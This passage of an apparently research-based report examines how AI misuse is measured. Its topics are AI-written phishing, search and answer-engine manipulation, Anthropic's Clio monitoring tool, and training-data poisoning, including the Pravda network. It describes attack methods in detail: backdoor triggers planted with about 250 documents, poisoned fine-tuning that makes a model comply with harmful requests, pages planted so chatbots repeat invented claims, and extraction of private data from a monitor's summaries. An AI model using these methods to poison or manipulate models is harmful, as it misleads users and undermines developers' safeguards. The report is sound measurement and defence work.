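If AI emails work as well as human ones, r is 1 and the factor is 1, whatever the prevalence. With s at 51%, the number of victims rises by about a quarter if r is 1.5, and falls by a tenth if r is 0.8. A prevalence study estimates s but not r.

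In the university experiment by Bethany and colleagues, the click rate for AI-written emails was about 1.12 times the rate for human-written ones (r ≈ 1.12). At a prevalence of 51%, that would mean roughly 6% more clicks overall. But the human author there was a communications professional. A spammer with poor English may gain much more from AI, and the evidence that AI is used for polishing points to this kind of user. However, clumsy emails may suit some frauds, because people who answer despite the mistakes are likely to be the easiest to deceive.

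An email provider could estimate r more directly by comparing how often recipients click on flagged and unflagged emails of the same type in the same month. But criminals who use AI may also have better mailing lists, which would make AI look more effective than it is. The detector's mistakes would usually have the opposite effect, because mislabeling some human emails as AI and some AI emails as human makes the two groups look more alike.

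The formula measures the number of victims, not how much they lose, so AI can do more harm by writing a small share of the attacks in an expensive crime than by writing most of the attacks in a minor one. Cidon says business email compromise costs US companies billions of dollars a year. If AI doubled the success rate of the 14% of those attacks that it wrote, losses would rise by 14%, which could easily exceed the extra losses from all AI-written spam.

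AI could also increase harm by making it cheaper to send more emails, but the share of spam that is AI-written doesn't measure total volume. If AI-written and human-written spam both doubled, the share would stay the same.

### Counting attacks

Attack counts do not show how much malicious material is AI-written. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, counts phishing websites and calls each one an attack. It observed 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of about 1%. In the second quarter of 2026, it counted 1,069,681, up 10.1% on the first quarter but still about 5% below the same quarter of 2025. June 2026 had the highest monthly total since April 2023.

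These numbers don't seem to show a sharp increase, even though AI was writing half of the spam in Barracuda's data by April 2025. This is some evidence, though not strong, that AI has partly replaced other ways of writing malicious email instead of only adding to the total. The evidence is limited because one phishing site can serve ten emails or ten million, and because the number of attacks might have fallen without AI.

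Counts of emails are less stable. The number of phishing email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. APWG attributes the initial fall to email systems that prevented users from forwarding suspicious messages to it, so the drop of more than half in six months is weak evidence that phishing by email declined.

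Muncaster (2026), in *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*, reports that the internet company Akamai's detections of online scams doubled between July 2025 and June 2026, passing six million in the second quarter of 2026. Akamai attributes the increase to criminals turning to more direct ways of making money from victims. A company's detections can also double because it has more customers or better tools.

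*Send to which account?* (2025), a study of an AI system that keeps scammers talking, cites a 2023 report by the security company SlashNext that linked ChatGPT to a 1,265% rise in phishing emails, or nearly 14 times as many. That link seems to rest largely on timing, and a before-and-after count can't identify the cause of the rise. Hao and colleagues at least looked for signs of AI in the emails themselves.

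### Incident databases

AI incident databases collect reports of events in which AI caused harm or could have done so. They are useful for finding examples of misuse that nobody anticipated. But they are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is, because they depend on what people notice and what journalists choose to cover.

The OECD's monitor logged the study by Hao and colleagues as an incident, under the heading *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails*. The entry classifies the event as "realized harm" on the grounds that AI-written emails are harder to detect and directly lead to harm. Both this explanation and the entry's summary are marked as AI-generated.

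The study estimated whether people or AI had written emails that a security company had already caught. It did not count victims or losses, so it measured no harm of this kind. The summary also says that AI generates over half of "all spam and malicious emails", although the study's estimate for business email compromise was 14%. The heading extends the result from one company's customers to the whole world. The OECD does warn that the monitor's content should not be reported as its official view.

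Entries are also a poor unit for counting because they vary so much in size. The single entry on hidden text covers more than a million phishing emails, and the one on the prevalence study covers a corpus of hundreds of thousands, but a single faked phone call that made the news could also be one entry. The total therefore depends on how reporters group events, and a year-to-year rise could come entirely from greater interest in AI.

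### Fraud losses and the missing baseline

Money lost to fraud is much closer to what people care about than who or what wrote the emails. The US Federal Trade Commission put reported consumer fraud losses for 2024 at $12.5 billion, a figure that *Send to which account?* cites to show the size of the problem. Official totals like this rarely record whether the criminal used AI, and victims often have no way of knowing.

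Reported losses also depend on victims' willingness to report them. If victims report 10% of their losses one year and 12% the next, the official total rises by a fifth without any additional fraud. Cidon says many victims are too embarrassed to go to the authorities. He also says that large technology companies and their customers own most of the relevant data, and that reliable, up-to-date statistics on cybercrime trends are not publicly available.

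In their review of 86 publications for the Carnegie Endowment, Lai and colleagues found nine attempts to measure impact. All were surveys or experiments on whether people could recognise AI content, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether seeing it affected their memory. None followed a real fraud or influence campaign to its result. The publications date from 2019 to 2024, so the review predates the study by Hao and colleagues, but including that study would have changed this finding little because it measured prevalence.

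Lai and colleagues also held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers on how to measure the changes that generative AI causes. The participants worked through seven areas of concern, including scams, elections and health care, and in six of them the proposed measurement depended on detecting AI content. The measurements also needed a baseline from before AI and a way to account for other influences.

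Fraud has a better baseline than most areas of misuse. Because it is illegal and involves money, authorities were already recording it before generative AI existed. For disinformation, Lai and colleagues found mostly separate case studies, with no consistent record of how much such operations used to produce. But even a perfect record of fraud losses would not be enough to isolate AI's effect, because faster payment systems, economic hardship and better-organised criminal groups could all raise losses over the same years in which AI spread.

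The most practical proposal from the workshop is to start with frauds that use a fake image, recording or video of somebody the victim knows. The victim can usually ask that person whether it was real, so authorities could count the confirmed cases and add up the losses without relying on a detector. Some of those victims would have paid anyway, perhaps after an ordinary phone call from a good impersonator, so the total would not equal the losses that AI added. The method also doesn't work for written messages, because a victim who learns that an email didn't come from its supposed sender still doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it.

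## Search manipulation: from pages published to pages seen

An attacker can send a malicious email directly to its target, but readers have to find a web page. Most do so through a search engine or an AI assistant that searches the web and summarises the results. Anyone who wants to mislead people through web pages therefore has to get these systems to select those pages, and publishing many pages does not guarantee that.

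### How search engines rank pages

A search engine copies pages by following links, indexes the words on them, and ranks the matching pages whenever someone enters a query. The ranking depends partly on how often the query's words appear on a page and where they appear, with different weights for places such as the title and the body (*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, 2019).

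Links also affect a page's ranking. PageRank, the algorithm Google started with, scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. The score can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on that page. Google has since added machine learning, including RankBrain in 2015. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) credits RankBrain with helping Google better interpret unusual queries.

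Search engine optimisation (SEO) means adapting a site so that it ranks higher. Much of it is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results had certainly been optimised.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Optimisation becomes manipulation when it uses false signals to raise a page's ranking. One method is to mass-produce pages, which Google's rule against "scaled content abuse" covers. Another is to build a network of sites that exist to link to other sites, so that the linked sites look more important than they are. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports 32 nearly identical AI-written sites on subjects such as jewellery and science. None carried advertisements, but all linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for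 links to improve their rankings.

A newer kind of manipulation targets AI answer engines, which retrieve web pages, pass them to a language model and return one answer with a few references. Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", the practice of writing and placing pages so that these engines repeat them. *GEO-Flag* (2026) warns that heavily optimised pages may become more visible than their authority or relevance justifies and displace more reliable sources. A reader who gets a single answer is less likely to notice this than one who gets a list of competing links.

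It is hard to classify a useful page as spam or legitimate content when AI wrote all of it and it exists to earn advertising income. One example is a page that correctly explains how long boiled eggs keep. AI authorship doesn't make it spam, since Google's rule applies equally to people and machines, and a Google spokesperson said in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) that not all content created with AI is spam. The income doesn't settle the question either, because He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 80% of the AI-dominated sites in their web sample and 60% of the others.

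The single egg page is therefore ordinary publishing. The judgement changes if the page belongs to a group like the largest one that He and Govindan linked to a single owner. That group had 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs and each with between 8,358 and 26,316 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Many of the posts may be accurate, but readers don't need thousands of articles about eggs, and the invented author gives them a false reason to trust what they read. Scale and deception seem to be better tests than usefulness, because an owner can want both to help readers and to capture search traffic.

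Counting AI-written pages therefore does not measure search manipulation, because some of those pages are legitimate and people can write spam by hand.

### Published, ranked and believed

The share of new pages that AI wrote is easy to confuse with the share of search results those pages occupy and the share of people who see and believe them. These shares can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose publishers release 10,000 new articles about a food supplement. AI wrote half of them, and every AI-written article claims that the supplement cures colds. In the same period, 100,000 people search for the supplement, and each sees ten results.

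| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New articles that AI wrote | 5,000 of 10,000 | 50% |
| Search results that lead to those articles | 50,000 of 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Searchers who open one | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1% |
| Searchers who open one and believe it | 100 of 100,000 | 0.1% |

The AI articles get fewer clicks than their share of results would suggest because most of them are near the bottom of the page. If the spammers published another 5,000 articles that ranked no better, AI's share of new articles would rise to 67%, but the number of people misled would stay at 100. If a single false article ranked first, 30% of searchers opened it, and a tenth of those believed it, it would mislead 3,000 people.

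The fake news network that Anthropic traced to a French agency had thousands of articles but little sign of real readers, which fits the pattern in the table.

### How many pages AI writes

The best-known count comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published in 2025 by the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite randomly selected 43,000 English-language articles and listicles published between January 2020 and May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It ran a detector on each and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector classified more than half of the text as AI-written. On this measure, AI articles overtook human ones in November 2024. Notebookcheck reported the AI share as 52%. Correcting that figure for the error rates Graphite measured gives about 50%, so it is safer to conclude that AI articles were as common as human ones than that they were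 more common.

Graphite has since replaced the study with one that averages three detectors and gives figures 3.3 points lower on average. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the new study sampled 55,400 web addresses and found that AI's share of new articles had stayed around half since early 2025.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied pages across the crawlable web rather than only new articles. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for detector error. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

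One would expect a lower figure for the whole web, because it includes pages from before ChatGPT. The trends are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues found that the whole-web share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the previous two years. If AI's share of new articles were constant and nothing else changed, growth across the whole web should slow as the total approached that share. The acceleration could come from people using AI to edit existing pages, from a larger volume of new pages, or from kinds of page that Graphite left out.

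Visokay and colleagues also compared sites by how central they are in the web's network of links. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least central sites and 11.6% of pages on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Weighting their figures by PageRank instead of counting every page equally gives a rough share of 16–21%, so someone following links at random would meet AI text somewhat less often than the 24% suggests. Real readers don't follow links at random, but the weighted share is closer to a measure of exposure than a page count is.

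NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counts "AI content farms", which are sites that publish large amounts of AI-generated and often inaccurate news for advertising income or as propaganda. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 of them in March 2026. Software now flags sites with a substantial share of AI content, and human analysts remove the false positives, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. In 2023, NewsGuard's analysts instead searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*.

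The change of method makes the trend hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that the count doubled within a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year means an average of about 125 new sites a month, so either content farms have recently begun to multiply much faster or NewsGuard has become better at finding them. The count also isn't given as a share of any total, and it doesn't measure how many people visit the sites.

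### Sampling the same searches for months

To measure which pages appear in search results, researchers can run a fixed set of queries on a schedule, save the results each time and classify the sites. Because the queries stay the same, a change in the results must come from the web, the search engine or the classification.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) is the model for this method. For that study, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones", covering products from common purchases to unusual ones such as anvils. They collected the top 20 results from Google (through the privacy service Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They recorded features such as the number of affiliate links, which earn a site commission when a reader buys something, and classified by hand the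 sites that appeared most often.

Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages returned by Google and 42% of those returned by Bing, compared with 2.35% of pages in a large general collection of the web. Some of that gap is natural, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, which often contain such links. A fairer baseline is 18%, the share of affiliate pages that a simple research search engine returned for the same queries. The pages at the top of the commercial engines' results also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text than those lower down.

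Because the study sampled results repeatedly, it could show that spam sites often disappeared soon after Google updated its ranking system, and that affiliate pages then slowly regained ground until the next update. Over the whole year, Google's results seem to have improved slightly on affiliate spam, while the text became more repetitive on all three engines. Despite its title, the study found a continuing contest between search engines and spammers rather than a steady decline. It is now mainly of historical interest because it ended in September 2023, when AI's share of new articles was still rising.

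Frequent sampling matters because two snapshots of search results could easily differ for reasons unrelated to spam. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that only 35.7% of the addresses Google returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared for it five months later.

A fixed set of queries can also misrepresent what people search for. Unless researchers weight the queries by popularity, a rare search for anvils counts as much as a common one for headphones, and a set chosen in 2022 will miss subjects that became popular later. Search engines may also treat researchers differently from ordinary users. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered result pages to visitors it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company put the affected share at 8.0% of its pages, while another estimated 5%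 to 20%, depending on the provider. A study running through that month could therefore record a change in results that no ordinary user saw.

### How much AI text reaches the results

Graphite says its separate study found that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Notebookcheck reports that they make up 14% of the content ranking in Google and 18% of ChatGPT's citations. Comparing these figures with the AI-generated share of new articles, which is half, can overstate how much AI content is filtered out, because many pages that rank well are old. For example, if half of the pages ranking in Google dated from before ChatGPT, AI would have written 28% of the newer half.

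A study of Bing by He and Govindan was less reassuring. Between February and August 2025, they entered 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow article titles and looked for sites whose text was mostly AI-generated. They judged each site on 15 pages, a method that wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites in tests. At least one AI-dominated site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries. The share of all results that came from such sites could be much smaller, since about one result in 18 would produce that figure if the sites were scattered at random.

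The true share was probably higher, since He and Govindan found enough suitable pages to classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results. Of the classified sites, 13.6% were AI-dominated. Their detector also works poorly on recent models' output. In September 2026 it missed all 67 new sites they had made with a commercial AI website builder.

Within the top 20, AI-dominated sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing barely pushed them down. This comparison is weak evidence about filtering as a whole because it omits any sites that Bing excluded altogether.

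AI answer engines need separate measurements. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini assistant. On average, any two of them shared less than a fifth of their combined sources, so a page that Google ranks low may still reach people through an assistant. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. That is close to Graphite's figure for ChatGPT, though neither figure measures how many of the sources were wrong.

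None of these studies observed readers. Search engines and AI companies hold the records of what people click, but those records would not show what people believed.

### Planted pages in AI answers

Researchers can test an answer engine's vulnerability by publishing an invented claim and asking about it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, did this for 56 data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information. For each, they made up a harmless claim (for example, that small aircraft at an air show are always red) and published one page about it. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

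The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted material they used or cited, so roughly 22% of all answers passed on invented material without a warning. Sceptical questions helped only slightly, and results did not differ greatly between assistants.

Whether a published page appeared depended on its visibility to search engines. Guerra and colleagues placed the pages at three levels of visibility. The success rate was 42.3% for the upper two levels combined, which held 41 of the 56 pages, and 31% overall. These figures imply that the least visible pages never appeared.

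These results are good evidence of causation because the researchers invented the claims. They apply to people who already know the unusual term or claim and ask about it. On a well-covered subject, a planted page has to compete with better sources. The one test tied to a heavily reported story succeeded 11.1% of the time, but it used a single page, which can't establish a general rate. The pro-Russian Pravda network has led to concern about Kremlin-linked sites appearing in chatbot answers. Guerra and colleagues cite research that likewise attributes their appearance to data voids, not to the volume of material published.

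In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial operation that promotes its clients on three Chinese publishing platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor, then traced other accounts through the client names in their posts. They found 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary goods and services but some for health products and financial services. The articles are relevant here because AI assistants distributed them, though Tang and colleagues did not determine whether AI wrote them.

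These accounts have few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, the platform where the search began. Yet when Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants the shopping questions that the articles targeted, between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages cited came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts, while the upper one includes any page naming the client, some of which must be genuine coverage. One cited account had three followers and had posted 915 promotional articles for 44 clients. A small audience used to be a fair sign that a page had little influence, but it no longer is if an assistant uses the page to answer many people's questions.

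A second set of questions covered 14 clients with sustained campaigns. The assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading competitor in 68%. How often they named a client was unrelated to how many articles the client had bought in the previous year, which is further evidence that volume is a poor guide to exposure. But with only 14 clients, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship.

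Tang and colleagues can't say how often the assistants would have named these companies without the campaign, because some of the companies also had independent coverage. In March 2026, a Chinese television programme provided a cruder test by showing a service get major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. This shows that such manipulation can work in a category with real competitors, but not how often it does. After the broadcast, the network used ranking headlines less on Bilibili, in 18% of promotional articles in September 2026 compared with 50% in December 2025. The number of accounts posting promotional articles each month did not fall. A filter trained on the old headlines would have missed much of the new material.

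### Finding the producers by grouping conversations

Clio, the Anthropic tool that exposed a group of accounts requesting search keywords, looks for manipulation while someone is still producing the material. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user asked for.
2. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
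3. A model reads samples from each group and gives it a title and description.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Grouping by meaning also catches requests that use different words for the same thing, which a search for identical text would miss.

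In the keyword case, the group was only a lead. Ordinary Clio reports hide small groups and can't be traced to individuals, but the version for safety work can be linked to accounts, and a few authorised staff may read the conversations. Anthropic removed the accounts only after those staff had investigated them.

The grouping proves only that many accounts asked for similar things. Students on the same marketing course might produce a similar cluster, so evidence that one person controlled the accounts has to come from elsewhere, such as shared registration details or matching schedules. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what users intend or establish that a kind of abuse is absent. If an operator spreads the work over several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. Tamkin and colleagues also don't report how many pages the keywords ended up on, or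 whether any of those pages ranked.

Later tools seem to supplement Clio more than replace it. Sumers and colleagues' hierarchical summaries usually follow one user at a time, so they can reveal a campaign run from a single account, whereas Clio needs a pattern across many conversations. Privacy limits how widely a company can share such results, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a way to extract private information from Clio's summaries despite its safeguards.

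## Dataset poisoning: small amounts of bad data in large training sets

In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, assistants repeated invented claims because they looked up the planted pages while answering. Data poisoning can affect even a model that never searches the web, because the attacker plants text where developers may collect it as training data.

Some attackers want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a particular cue called the trigger. Others want to manipulate the model's beliefs, so that it favours a claim or a product whenever the subject comes up. Some may just want to make the model worse. Attackers can target either pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or fine-tuning, the refinement that follows.

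### Poisoning, planted pages and pollution

Confusingly, people often use "poisoning" for planted pages that an assistant looks up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a 46,000-follower Reddit community about data poisoning, and reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages retrieved for that search, so the prank is not evidence that any model learned the claim in training.

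An AI company can stop an assistant from using a bad website by blocking its address, but that doesn't undo what the model has already learned from the site. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes full retraining as the only fix. That may be too pessimistic, since further training on clean text has weakened some backdoors in experiments.

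Data poisoning is deliberate, which distinguishes it from the general spread of AI-generated text on the web. Training on that text may make models worse, but most people who publish it are not trying to influence a model.

Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor by chance. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A bad answer also wouldn't prove that the training data was poisoned. A model that repeats a false claim may have learned it from poisoned documents or from people who believed it. It may also have found the claim on a page it had just retrieved, or made it up.

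### How much poison a model needs

Early research was largely about getting material into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular datasets. The makers of many web-scale datasets distribute lists of web addresses instead of fixed copies, so the content can change after they have checked it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have altered 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60. They also supplied a patch that lets people check whether downloaded files have changed. At the time they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

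At the time, researchers usually measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. One earlier pretraining experiment had shown that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to cause several kinds of misbehaviour. This was somewhat reassuring about large models, because 0.1% of a very large training set is more text than most attackers could insert.

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published it in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio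 for using a computing budget efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

They tested a behaviour that was harmless in itself, producing gibberish when the trigger appeared. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, whatever the model's size. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text.

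Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another, they poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

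A plausible explanation is that when a backdoor's trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing, a model can train on billions more ordinary pages without learning anything that contradicts the poisoned ones. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which would help offset the dilution of the poisoned data.

### 250 documents as a share of a training set

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was about 0.00016%. The table compares these 250 documents with the number of the same length that an attacker would need if poisoning required a fixed 0.1% of the training tokens. The last row is an invented example of a much larger training set.

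| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Invented example | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | 8.9 million |

A larger training set protects a model if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, because the attacker must then plant more documents. But if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger training set makes the attack easier, since the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents.

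Spot checks are also almost useless when the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come from 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 100,000 of them at random would have only about a 9% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic filters are more promising. A filter that removed 99% of the poisoned documents would force the attacker to place about 25,000 to have 250 left.

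The last row of the table depends on the result holding for a training set almost 60 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues used, and their experiment can't show that it does. They also tried only three doses, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could rise somewhat with model size within that range without their noticing.

Producing gibberish is probably an easy behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a specific situation, may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the language experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

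### False medical claims

Medical misinformation is closer to a harm an attacker might want to cause. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced small parts of a popular training set with false medical text, trained models on the result and had clinicians judge the answers. Replacing 0.001% of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

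The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have noticed the damage. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

The number of articles an attacker needs depends heavily on whether this dose is a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of articles. For a training set of 2 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 40,000 such articles if the share has to stay at 0.001%, but only 2,000 if the number stays the same regardless of the training set's size. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not settle this, because the medical study used no trigger and its false claims had to compete with accurate articles on the same subjects.

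### From a web page into a trained model

In all these training experiments the researchers put the poisoned text directly into the training set, whereas an outside attacker has to get it past crawlers and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comment sections would get through. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and simulated the remaining steps on saved copies, without posting anything:

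- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the language and quality filters that developers had used for a recent open training set.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. The real number of pages is probably higher, because the calculation treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, but moderators would delete many of the comments.

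Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues had used but left about two thirds of the false claims in place. Gibberish output, the easiest behaviour to study in a laboratory, may therefore be one of the easier ones to filter out.

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models became more likely to prefer the favoured company. For a given share of these tokens, the effect was about as strong in large models as in small ones, particularly at the higher shares.

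This fits poorly with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. The largest model was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same share of poison meant about 20 times as many poisoned documents. If only the number mattered, the largest model should have been more biased, unless the effect had already levelled off. The number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly constant for backdoors but not for opinions about well-known companies, which clean text also discusses.

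Fine-tuning on clean examples removed much of the bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The result is encouraging, though all these models are tiny by current standards.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures general damage rather than a planted behaviour: how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its training data rises. It reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. The amount of poisoned data that matters for one behaviour or stage of training may therefore be a poor guide to the amount that matters for another.

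### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of dataset poisoning outside the laboratory. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers it. An American non-profit estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English sites had only about 955 visitors a month.

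Few people read the sites, so many researchers suspect that the operators are writing for AI systems, a tactic the researchers call "LLM grooming". Publishing so much for so few readers is some evidence of this, but an operator might do the same to flood search results or to impress a client with the volume of work.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the network famous. The company tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the sites and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers. In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which found a rate of 5%.

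| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 questions, including 5 adapted from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 from ten chatbots | 416 from four chatbots |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a note of caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 34% | 5% |
| Answers citing the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ far more in their failure rates than in how often the chatbots cited the network. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the questions and the scoring of the answers.

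NewsGuard prompted the chatbots about each claim as an innocent user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the safeguards. In one prompt, it asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, which he had not done. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbot to answer yes or no. Their approach better estimates how chatbots respond when someone sincerely asks about such a claim. NewsGuard's mix of prompts measures how well the chatbots resist pressure to repeat false claims, but NewsGuard published only the combined rate, so readers can't tell how many failures came from the malign prompts.

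Timing may also have contributed. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, and companies could have fixed some of the publicised failures by then.

The reply attributes the citations to data voids, the poorly covered subjects on which Guerra and colleagues planted their pages. Besides NewsGuard's questions, it used three questions about broad claims that journalists have widely debunked, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five about obscure details that only the network's stories had reported. The broad questions produced no citations of the network in 96 answers, the obscure ones produced 20 in 160, and NewsGuard's produced 14 in 160.

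This is fairly good evidence that gaps in coverage matter, though it rests on few questions. Most chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so 32 answers to one question provide much less evidence than answers to 32 different questions. Citations also varied by chatbot, with Copilot accounting for 28 of the 34 and ChatGPT and Gemini never citing the network. Gemini nevertheless confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, so checking only citations would have missed the worst performer.

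The reply's subtitle goes too far in saying that the citations reflect gaps, "not manipulation". Manipulation could have put the network's page online, and a gap could then have led a search tool to pick it. Ridl likewise argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas an operator exploiting gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even if it doesn't target them.

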